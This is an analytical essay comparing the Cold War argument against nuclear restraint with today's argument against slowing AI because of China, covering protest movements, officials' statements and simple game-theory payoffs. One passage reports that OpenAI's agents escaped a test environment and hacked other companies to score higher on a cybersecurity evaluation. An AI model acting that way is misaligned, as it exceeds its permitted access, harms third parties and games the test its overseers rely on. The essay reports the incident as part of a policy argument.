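# The adversary argument against restraint: the Soviet Union in the nuclear debate and China in the AI debate

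## The two movements and the two rivals

The adversary argument is the claim that a country should not restrain a dangerous technology because doing so would help a hostile rival. Opponents of nuclear disarmament in the United States and Western Europe made this argument about the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War. Opponents of a slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI), many of them American, now make it about China.

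In both debates, restraint means any deliberate limit on building, testing or deploying a technology, from a slowdown to a ban. Unilateral restraint does not depend on what the rival does. Under mutual restraint, each side holds back on condition that the other does the same, so each needs some means of verification, the arms controllers' term for checking that the other is keeping the agreement.

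In an arms race each side builds because the other is building, and neither ends up safer. Game theorists often model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing to build whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both stop. Journalists have applied the comparison to AI companies, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The model explains why unilateral restraint is rare, but it depends on the assumption that continuing to build is the better choice for each side. Nuclear disarmers disputed that assumption, and some AI campaigners dispute it now.

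### Two waves of protest against nuclear weapons

The first wave grew out of fear of fallout. In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk. In November 1957 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* asking all countries to stop testing. By the following summer SANE had about 130 local chapters and 25,000 members. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which began in London early in 1958, went further and demanded that Britain give up its nuclear weapons whether or not anyone else did. A few thousand people joined its first Easter march, from London to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, and by the early 1960s the closing rallies drew tens of thousands.

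Both groups had to make their case while Soviet power seemed to be growing. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a few weeks before SANE's advertisement, and in September 1961 it resumed nuclear tests after a joint pause of nearly three years. The protests declined after August 1963, when the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

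The second wave followed the collapse of détente, the easing of relations between the two blocs in the 1970s. The Soviet government was replacing older missiles with the SS-20, a more accurate weapon that threatened Western Europe, and NATO responded by deciding to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles there. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, date the turning point to autumn 1979, when the Senate Armed Services Committee voted against ratifying SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range missiles and bombers. Until then, they recall, disarmament had been a lesser cause than opposition to nuclear power stations. The campaign against nuclear power could bring 150,000 people to Washington, and its organisers often shunned disarmers as cranks or a political liability.

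In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", the founding text of the Nuclear Freeze. She asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Between them they already had more than 50,000, by her figures, and planned to build 20,000 more. Her proposal depended on parity, a rough balance of forces in which neither side has a usable advantage, because a halt at parity would leave neither side behind. The Soviet government had turned down an American offer of a partial freeze in the 1960s because it was behind and feared that a freeze would keep it there.

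The Freeze grew through town meetings and ballots. In November 1980 it carried 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. On 12 June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York. That autumn the question went to voters in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. The Freeze won in nine of the ten states and lost in three of the localities.

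The Freeze's effect on policy is harder to judge. In December 1982 Congress refused President Reagan money to begin manufacturing the MX, a new long-range missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway credit the Freeze with stimulating this revolt, which they consider the first defeat of a modern president over a major weapons appropriation. But they also report that two plans for basing the missile had failed and that Congress withheld the money only until the administration found a workable one, so technical doubts contributed to the defeat. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a Freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Republican majority in the Senate blocked it. The campaign had faded well before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles.

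In Western Europe the immediate target was the new missiles. The alliance European Nuclear Disarmament opposed the Soviet SS-20s as well as the American weapons. An estimated five million people joined anti-nuclear demonstrations in the autumn of 1983. Many European groups, including CND, also wanted their own governments to act first. This made them more vulnerable to the adversary argument than the Freeze, whose supporters could reply that they were asking the Soviet Union to stop too.

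### The campaigns to slow AI

The AI campaigns concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train them with very large amounts of compute, the chips and processing work used to train and run AI models. Campaigners warn of several dangers, most often loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them.

The first large appeal came on 22 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A halt to the training of more capable systems, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met, is called an AI pause. The letter received 31,810 signatures. It describes a race between laboratories and does not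 mention China.

Two months later Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and went on to demonstrate at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. It asks for a global pause set by treaty. PauseAI alludes to the rival without naming it when it accepts that no country or company can be expected to pause for long and risk its competitive position while others carry on.

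On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the same day. The signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories were an unusually mixed group, ranging from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

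The next appeal came from employees of the leading AI companies, a week after a serious accident. Axios reported that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. On 28 July the employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. One version carries 1,171 names, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count for the following day.

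The signatories asked only for the means to slow down later if the need arose. OpenAI's public reply, which appears in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, likewise placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The employees identified the obstacle as the intense competitive pressure on each company and each country not to slow down unilaterally.

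Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed the letter. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published a more definite plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. By pacing he meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities, not halting it. He also thought that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

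China was by now at the centre of the argument. Amodei wanted to keep China from getting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment during any slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump still rejected a slowdown. In remarks quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Chinese government dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook.

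Amodei has since used a form of the adversary argument himself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November sequel that proposes legislation, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and the first reason it gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. People who want AI to slow down therefore disagree about how much weight the rival deserves. PauseAI wants a treaty that binds every country to stop, while Amodei wants a slower pace that preserves the American lead. The lead is the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of the other's.

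The AI campaigns are also much smaller than the Freeze was, at least by number of signatures. The superintelligence statement, the largest of these appeals, had 134,015 at a later count. Freeze campaigners delivered more than 2.3 million to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations in 1982, when signatures had to be collected in person. The AI campaigns do, however, have support from people who build the technology. The Freeze's supporters included George Kennan, the diplomat who had shaped the early American policy of containing the Soviet Union, and William Colby, who had run the CIA, but both had left office. Amodei still runs one of the companies he wants to slow. He therefore knows the risks unusually well, but he also has a commercial interest in the terms of any slowdown, since by his own account coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up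 their commercial advantage.

### Where the comparison strains

Governments ordered, paid for and owned every nuclear warhead, so a government that agreed to stop building them could stop. Frontier AI models are built by companies, mostly with private money, and several of these companies compete inside the United States. If one American company paused, it would lose ground to its American competitors long before Chinese competition became a concern. The companies can't easily agree to hold back together, because agreements between rivals to limit what they make can violate competition law. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's help. The AI case thus involves two races, one between companies and one between countries, and a remedy for the first does not settle the second.

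Nuclear weapons are also easier for an inspector to count than AI capability is to measure. A missile silo shows up in a satellite photograph, and a large underground explosion registers on seismographs in other countries. Warheads are harder to count, which is why the SALT agreements limited launchers, but both are physical objects, and the two sides knew roughly what they were comparing. AI capability has no comparable unit, so researchers estimate it by testing models, and the result depends on the tests. The 2023 letter set its threshold at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" without giving a measure of power. Proposals for AI treaties therefore tend to focus on compute, because chips are physical objects kept in buildings. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, takes past arms control agreements as a model and suggests an international body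 that would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs, but grants that telling benign AI from dangerous AI would remain difficult.

Restraint in AI could delay civilian benefits in a way that a nuclear freeze would not. A country that gives up its next thousand warheads loses nothing that its hospitals or factories were using, and Forsberg could argue that a freeze would free money for schools and housing. The same AI model that finds weaknesses in other people's software may also write a company's programs or help a laboratory look for drugs. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He sells the technology, but even a much weaker version of his forecast would mean that some people would die because of a delay. The organisers of the superintelligence statement try to avoid this loss by separating controllable tools for medicine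 and energy, which they want, from systems that surpass people at nearly everything. It is unclear whether developers could keep the two apart in practice, since the most capable models today are general-purpose.

Finally, the evidence of danger differs between the two debates. By 1957 everyone knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city, and people argued about whether restraint would make its use more or less likely. The size of the danger from AI is itself in dispute. The worst incident Amodei can cite, the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as he says himself. His case rests on what a more capable group of agents with the same faults might do six to twelve months later. A reader who doubts that forecast has less reason to accept any risk from China in order to slow down.

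## The argument, premise by premise

Politicians seldom spell out the adversary argument in full. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. The rival will not stop.
2. If we restrain ourselves, we lose our lead or fall further behind.
3. A world in which the rival leads is worse than the danger of going on.
4. No agreement could bind the rival.

Therefore we should not restrain ourselves.

The first three premises count only against unilateral restraint. Someone who accepts all three can still want a treaty, because a treaty would change what the rival does. Opponents of the Nuclear Freeze and of PauseAI's treaty therefore also need the claim that no agreement could bind the rival, or some other objection to a halt on both sides.

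### What officials have said

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, used the recent past as evidence that Moscow would not stop. In *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), published the day after that November's referendums, it denied that the two powers were racing each other. It counted three new or significantly upgraded American strategic missiles since 1971 and at least nineteen Soviet ones. By this account, the United States had slowed down during the 1970s while the Soviet Union had carried on. The count is a poor measure of the balance of forces because it lists some modifications of a single missile separately, but it is relevant to how the rival behaves when America holds back.

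Opponents of an AI slowdown usually assert this premise without such evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a submission in which OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". A government determined to overtake a rival may still be willing to stop if the rival stops, and the warning leaves open whether China would.

President Reagan relied mainly on the claim that restraint would leave America behind. At a news conference on 31 March, a reporter asked him why he did not negotiate a freeze immediately and then reductions. He replied that "on balance, the Soviet Union does have a definite margin of superiority" (Reagan Library, 1982). *Time*'s *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* quotes him more fully, as saying that a freeze would therefore be "disadvantageous—in fact even dangerous", and notes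 that none of his recent predecessors had gone nearly so far in suggesting American inferiority. *Fallacies of the Freeze People*, an article on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, went further and predicted about five years of acute danger even after Reagan's new weapons were in place.

Reagan objected that a freeze would lock the United States into second place. That would be so even if the Soviet Union stopped on the same day and never cheated, so his objection depends on neither the premise that the rival will not stop nor the premise that no agreement could bind it. It does depend on the Soviet Union having been ahead, and Forsberg, who had designed the Freeze on the assumption of parity, thought it was not.

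American officials in 2026 argue from the opposite position because they believe their country is ahead. In *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, Murphy (2026) reports that the Speaker of the House said on CNN on 13 September, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." This argument works against a moratorium in America alone, but much less well against a mutual halt, which would tend to preserve whatever lead the United States has. China now has reason to fear being frozen in second place, as the Soviet Union feared in the 1960s. An American who opposes a mutual halt in order to protect the lead must also argue that China would cheat or could catch up during the halt by copying.

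Johnson's position is less strict than his warning suggests. He told CNN that it was fine if the companies wanted to slow down, and he describes Congress as less qualified than the companies to judge the details (Phifer 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). But a slowdown the companies choose would delay them as much as an equally long one imposed by Congress, so part of his objection must be to legislation. He could reasonably answer that a company can speed up again quickly, while a law takes time to repeal, but he would still be conceding that some slowing is compatible with competing against China.

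A country that holds back would also lose less ground if its rival's progress depends on its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. If Chinese companies depend on it as heavily as Bessent implies, slower American progress would give them less to copy. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026) draws this conclusion, predicting that an American slowdown would slow China as well.

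Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, challenges the premise on different grounds. He asks whether moving faster produces a lasting lead, whether safety rules slow development much, and whether the added speed makes a country more secure than the oversight it gave up would have. His doubt that leads last applies to any form of restraint, but his argument that good rules can help innovation applies mainly to regulation, since a pause delays development by definition.

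### Comparing two dangers

Defenders of the premise that a world led by the rival is worse than the danger of going on can argue that the rival's victory would be terrible or that the danger is small. Bessent made the first argument at a Breitbart News event on 8 September, where he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," as The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports. President Trump dismissed the danger in a post of 14 September, quoted in the Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026), calling the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX".

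Only a day earlier, in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump had instead argued that winning would itself help to address the risks, which implies that there are some. This position is stronger because it does not require anyone to believe that advanced AI is harmless. It holds that someone will build the dangerous systems, and that the United States would handle them better. But it also assumes that the winner would use its lead to make the technology safer. If the winner uses the whole lead to stay ahead, the danger arrives just as quickly, whichever country wins.

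The comparison depends on how much restraint changes each danger, so neither a frightening rival nor a small accident risk is enough to settle it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a slowdown would raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 20 to 30 per cent and cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 8 per cent. Because it would add ten percentage points to one risk and remove only two from the other, the slowdown is worth having only if the catastrophe is more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who regards a Chinese lead as a serious setback and loss of control as human extinction will easily accept that trade, while someone who regards the two as equally final will refuse it.

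In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch make a more careful case for racing, in response to the 2023 call for a six-month pause. They distinguish two kinds of race. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line and a permanent result, and it doesn't matter who was ahead at the halfway mark. An indefinite race, such as the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War, has no finish line. Positions matter throughout, and a loser can recover. They place AI in the second group and argue that even a brief Chinese lead would be dangerous, because Xi Jinping might see a closing window in which to move against Taiwan.

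Prasad and Welch cite Japan's leaders in 1941, who attacked the United States because they expected to become ever more dependent on it. This example can also support the opposite worry, since a Chinese government that saw the American lead growing each year might feel the same pressure to act before it was too late. Prasad and Welch also allow an exception if fears about the existential safety of AI become overwhelming, so they accept that the comparison could one day have the opposite result.

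Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins describes a race with a finish line, which is hard to combine with the idea of an ongoing race. Falling behind for a few months matters only near the finish if the outcome is permanent, and the United States could recover from a Chinese lead if it is reversible. An opponent of restraint who claims that the outcome is permanent and that the race is always urgent needs evidence for both claims.

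### Whether an agreement could bind the rival

In 1982 opponents of the Freeze argued openly that a freeze agreement could not be trusted. The Heritage Foundation considered a freeze "highly difficult, if not impossible" to verify and cited surveys in which Americans opposed any agreement that relied on the Soviet Union to police itself.

In 2026 the administration objects to broad agreements on different grounds. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He rejected global rules as undesirable, without mentioning whether China would obey them.

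Bessent has gone further towards agreement than the strongest form of the argument would allow. On 10 November he said in New York that the United States and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other to serious incidents. Ten days later he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he treats this understanding as separate from the competition, in which American laboratories must keep their lead. No written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human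 control of military SI*, so it is weak evidence that China can be held to a promise, but it does suggest that the administration thinks some promises from Beijing are worth having.

### Three games

Even if all four premises sound plausible, the conclusion depends on what each side stands to gain or lose. In the tables below, two countries each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. Each cell lists our payoff first and the rival's second. Higher is better, and the numbers are only illustrative.

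The prisoner's dilemma pays 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 1 for restraint alone.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival restrains itself, we get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If it races, we get 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. We do better by racing whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and end with 2, although they could both have had 3 by holding back. The argument against unilateral restraint is valid in this game. It succeeds against a treaty only if no agreement could bind the rival, because an enforceable one would leave both sides better off.

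Governments also make this choice more than once, which gives reciprocity a chance to work. Suppose each side holds back until the other cheats, then races forever. Each side gets 3 a round while both keep the bargain, but a side that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, mutual restraint can last if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. But each side must be able to detect the other's cheating, and cheating once must not decide the contest. A race can meet the second condition only if the first side to win doesn't win for good.

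The assurance game changes two numbers. Mutual restraint is now worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3, perhaps because the winner of a race would own a technology it could not control.

| Assurance game | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The best reply is now to do whatever the rival does. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint pays us 1 + 3*p* on average and racing pays 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. The adversary argument is valid here only if we have good reason to expect the rival to race, so it depends mainly on the premise that the rival will not stop. Inspection would help each government trust the other, but neither has to be forced to give up something it wants.

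In the shared-disaster game any racing, by either side, pays both countries 0. Mutual restraint pays 3.

| Shared-disaster game | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **We race** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The argument fails because a country gains nothing by racing, whether or not its rival races. A country that expects its rival to race has no reason to join in, but it has no strong reason to hold back either, because the disaster will happen either way. Its interest is in persuading the rival not to race or preventing it from racing.

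Changing the probability of disaster can turn one of these games into another. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma includes a probability *d* that racing, by one side or both, ends in a disaster that leaves both with 0. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − *d*) on average, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. When *d* is below one quarter, racing alone remains the most attractive outcome and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Above one quarter, mutual restraint becomes the best outcome, which makes it an assurance game. When *d* reaches 1, it is the shared disaster. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs chosen, but any similar set of payoffs has one. Two people with the same values and the same opinion of Beijing can therefore disagree about an AI pause because one puts the risk of disaster at 5 per cent and the other at 50.

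This effect remains even if we fear the rival more. If the risk of disaster is one half, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one third. Now suppose, in the spirit of Bessent's warning, that being left behind is as bad as the disaster and has a value of 0. That chance must then be above one half, but we would still prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

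Much of the dispute is about which of these games the two countries are playing. Trump's talk of a hoax implies that the risk of disaster is near zero, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Abiri thinks racing ends in systems nobody can control, which is close to a shared disaster, and concludes that the only way to win is not to play. The rival's estimate of the risk matters too. If Beijing thought the danger small, it would have every reason to race, even if the American government were convinced of the danger. The scholar in Homeland Security News Wire is hopeful because China appears to present unregulated AI as a common threat, but a government may say so for diplomatic advantage.

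Reagan's case against the Freeze fits none of the tables, because they treat the two sides alike. If the weaker side would be worse off under a mutual halt than if both sides kept racing, it will refuse even a perfectly enforced halt. His critics had to show that the United States was not behind, or that a gap of that size didn't matter when each side could destroy the other.

### Bargaining strength and loyalty

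Reagan also argued that America had to build weapons before it could bargain. In a radio address on 17 April 1982 (Reagan Library), he warned that the Soviet Union "will not come to any conference table bearing gifts" and that America must show the will to reach parity by its own effort. He had said in March that a freeze would "militate against any negotiations". The Heritage Foundation's reasoning was that Soviet leaders would not trade superior weapons for inferior American ones.

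This argument for building strength before negotiating assumes that the rival can eventually be bound. It therefore conflicts with the premise that no agreement could ever bind the rival, although a person could consistently hold that missile reductions are easier to check than a halt to all production. The argument is weak because the rival can reason the same way. If both governments insist on negotiating from strength, both have to build before they talk, and the weapons each builds to bring about an agreement give the other a reason to delay one. The AI version is less developed. Bessent defends the American lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models, but does not propose trading it for a later slowdown on both sides.

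The charge of disloyalty is made against people who ask for restraint. On 4 October 1982, Reagan said that the Freeze was inspired by some who wanted "the weakening of America", in a recording broadcast on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982). In another speech the same day, he granted that millions of demonstrators were sincere but called them "manipulated" (Reagan Library transcript, 1982). Trump drew no such distinction in a post on 14 September 2026, reproduced in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*. He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, said that "the only one that is happy about it is China" and warned "Traitors" to beware.

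None of this bears directly on whether restraint would weaken the country. Even a foreign agent can recommend a sound policy, and a policy may please a rival because both countries gain from it, as they do from mutual restraint in all three games. But the charge can affect how people judge the argument. Most voters can't estimate the risk of an AI disaster and have to rely on the engineers and scientists who warn of it. If voters come to regard these experts as servants of China, they will discount the warnings and see less danger in going on.

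## The charge of serving the enemy

People who accuse a peace movement of serving the enemy may mean that the rival controls it, so that its leaders take orders or depend on money from abroad. They may mean that the rival influences it, by planting agents, spreading propaganda or helping to raise turnout at marches, but cannot direct it. Or they may mean only that the rival would gain if the campaigners got what they wanted.

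Evidence such as bank transfers, instructions or a change of line after a speech in Moscow can support or refute the charge that the enemy controls or influences a movement. The charge that the movement's proposal is convenient for the enemy could be true even if the movement had no foreign contacts. Time's *How Sane the SANE?*, written a few months after SANE's first advertisement, complained that opponents of nuclear tests were doing "precisely what the sworn enemies of religion, liberty and peace itself" told them to do. Whether a test ban would have helped Moscow depended on its terms and on the balance of forces, so the charge of convenience only restates the adversary argument.

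A charge of disloyalty, including any of these three, does not show that a proposal is unsound. Proof that the rival controls a movement would still matter, because a controlled movement might lie about the facts or drop its demands on the rival when told to. One useful test is therefore whether the movement ever asks for something the rival does not want.

### What the Soviet Union did

The World Peace Council failed that test. It began in Paris in 1949 as part of what Stalin's critics called his "peace offensive", and its first campaign, the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, demanded a ban on atomic weapons when the Soviet Union had very few. France expelled the council in 1951 and Austria outlawed it in 1957. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* (1982) traces this history and quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who said in January 1961 that "the banner of peace enables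 us to rally the masses around us". Gus Hall, who led the American Communist Party, then told its members to support the existing peace groups and build more.

Heritage's main example of success is the campaign against the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill with radiation more than with blast. In August 1977 the Dutch Communist Party started an appeal against it and drew in church groups. Heritage says most of their members didn't know who was behind it. The campaign collected more than a million signatures, and 40,000 people marched through Amsterdam in March 1978. Three weeks later President Carter postponed the weapon, and Heritage concludes that the Soviet Union had won.

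The dates in Heritage's own account make that conclusion doubtful. The *Washington Post* revealed the weapon on 4 June 1977, and American newspapers attacked it for two weeks before *Pravda* did. A leading West German Social Democrat denounced it in July, a month before the Dutch appeal. The Communists organised and enlarged opposition that already existed, and the order of events can't show how much their share of the protest influenced Carter.

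### SANE and Women Strike for Peace

A few days before SANE's large rally at Madison Square Garden in May 1960, Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat on the Internal Security Subcommittee, began to investigate whether communists had infiltrated the group. He subpoenaed Henry Abrams, who had helped plan the rally. SANE's chairman, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, wanted the political establishment to take the group seriously. According to Pace University's history of the disarmament movement, he and the board chose to exclude communists instead of fighting Dodd. In November they revoked the charters of the New York groups and set up new ones. Many New York members resented having to reapply.

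The year after the purge, the subcommittee, under Senator James Eastland, repeated the accusations, and SANE's political director had to explain that the group had already dealt with the matter. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, one of SANE's sponsors, says in The Harvard Crimson's *Back Sane Against Eastland* that the committee wanted to discredit the whole disarmament movement by linking it to communism. If he was right, no number of expulsions would have satisfied it. According to EBSCO's reference article on SANE, Cousins's confused response to Dodd compromised the group's early success, but the test ban treaty of 1963 also hastened the fall in membership.

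The chemist Linus Pauling took the opposite course. He had organised a petition against nuclear tests, and when the same subcommittee demanded the names of scientists who had helped him, he refused to give them. *Men of Good Will* (1960), an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, called the demand persecution. Pauling's refusal put him at risk of prosecution for contempt of Congress, but it protected his colleagues' reputations.

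Women Strike for Peace answered this charge most successfully. The group began in November 1961, when thousands of women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest against nuclear tests. In December 1962 the House Committee on Un-American Activities summoned some of the women to hearings it later published as *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement*. The committee had in evidence Gus Hall's instructions to his party, which showed what American communists hoped to do but did not show whether the women had followed their lead. Supporters packed the room, some with babies, applauded the witnesses and gave them flowers. Dagmar Wilson, one of the founders, testified that she could not keep communists out, did not want to, and would like everyone in the world to join. Several newspapers mocked the committee.

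Unlike SANE, Women Strike for Peace kept no membership list and issued no charters, so it had nobody to expel and investigators had little to demand. Its members also cared less than Cousins did about whether senators approved of them.

Even so, the label lasted. In September 1982 Senator Jeremiah Denton, an Alabama Republican, tried to delay a resolution for a National Peace Day because he distrusted Peace Links, an anti-nuclear group behind it. His speech is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), a collection of White House papers. Denton objected that Women Strike for Peace sat on the group's advisory council and was affiliated with a women's federation under Soviet control. The council also included the General Federation of Women's Clubs, and a Democratic senator's wife had founded Peace Links. Denton said the group lent itself to Soviet exploitation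 "however unwittingly", which is at most a claim of influence. The Senate passed the resolution without a dissenting vote.

### Reagan, the KGB and the Freeze

Denton put into the *Congressional Record* an article by John Barron, a *Reader's Digest* editor who had written a book about the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Barron claimed that the KGB had "helped organize and inaugurate" the Freeze. He attributed this to three intelligence services, which he would not name. His published evidence included a conference of about 300 American activists in March 1981. Two of the guests were Soviet, and Barron said that one of them, an embassy counsellor named Yuri Kapralov, was a KGB officer.

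On 11 November 1982, a reporter asked Reagan whether he had evidence for his remarks the previous month about manipulation. Reagan said there was plenty. He said that most of the campaigners were sincere, but that foreign agents had been sent to "help instigate and help create and keep such a movement going". This was a much stronger claim than that the agents had influenced the movement, because it meant they had helped start it.

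The next day his spokesman, Larry Speakes, read out a list of sources. According to the transcript, also at the Reagan Library, they were State Department reports on Soviet operations in general, a House report on forgeries, and articles from magazines such as *Reader's Digest*. Speakes dated the House report to February 1980, two months before Forsberg published the Freeze's founding text. A *Washington Post* article in the same file shows that the evidence had become circular, since the White House cited Barron in support of the President while Barron told the newspaper that the President had confirmed his data. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who said he had access to as much intelligence as Reagan did, denied that any agency had ever suggested that the Soviet Union was behind the Freeze.

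Forsberg replied in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. Barron had emphasised that the 1981 conference came a month after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, mentioned a freeze in a speech, but Forsberg pointed out that planning for the conference had begun the previous September. The organisers had invited the two Soviet guests to explain in public how Moscow might respond to a freeze. The guests were unenthusiastic and urged the Americans to ratify SALT II instead. Barron had also noted that a prominent Freeze supporter attended the first meeting of a pro-Soviet group, the US Peace Council. Forsberg said the supporter stayed for two hours, to make sure his own organisation was not involved.

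A government analysis of 23 November, in the same White House file, supports her view of Moscow's attitude. Officials who monitored the Soviet press and radio found that Soviet leaders praised the movement but avoided endorsing its specific proposals. The movement's strength in the spring of 1982 seemed to have surprised Soviet commentators. Brezhnev had offered a much narrower freeze, on deploying new long-range weapons. The analysts used only published material, so they could not see what the KGB was doing in secret, but their findings suggest that protest against Reagan's policies suited Moscow better than the Freeze proposal did.

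The following month, on 10 December, the House intelligence committee released an edited record of hearings it had held in July (American Bar Association 1983). Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of intelligence and the main witness on the peace movement, said that the KGB secretly passed money to the American Communist Party, two of whose members had set up the US Peace Council in 1979 as a branch of the World Peace Council. KGB officers had asked their contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. Both councils took part in planning the New York rally of 12 June 1982, but O'Malley did not attribute the large turnout to them or to the party.

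The two sides drew different conclusions from this testimony. Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the committee, said that the hearings contained no evidence that Moscow directed or manipulated the Freeze. Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff thought that they proved the President right. His memorandum of 4 January 1983 led William Clark, the national security adviser, to send Reagan two pages of extracts, including O'Malley's remark about the turnout. But in a note to the press office the same day, *Presidential Press Conference*, deGraffenreid (1983) advised that Reagan say no more on the subject and described what he had said as a "careful and limited statement that there is influence". O'Malley's testimony supports a statement of that kind, but not Reagan's claim in November that foreign agents helped to create the movement.

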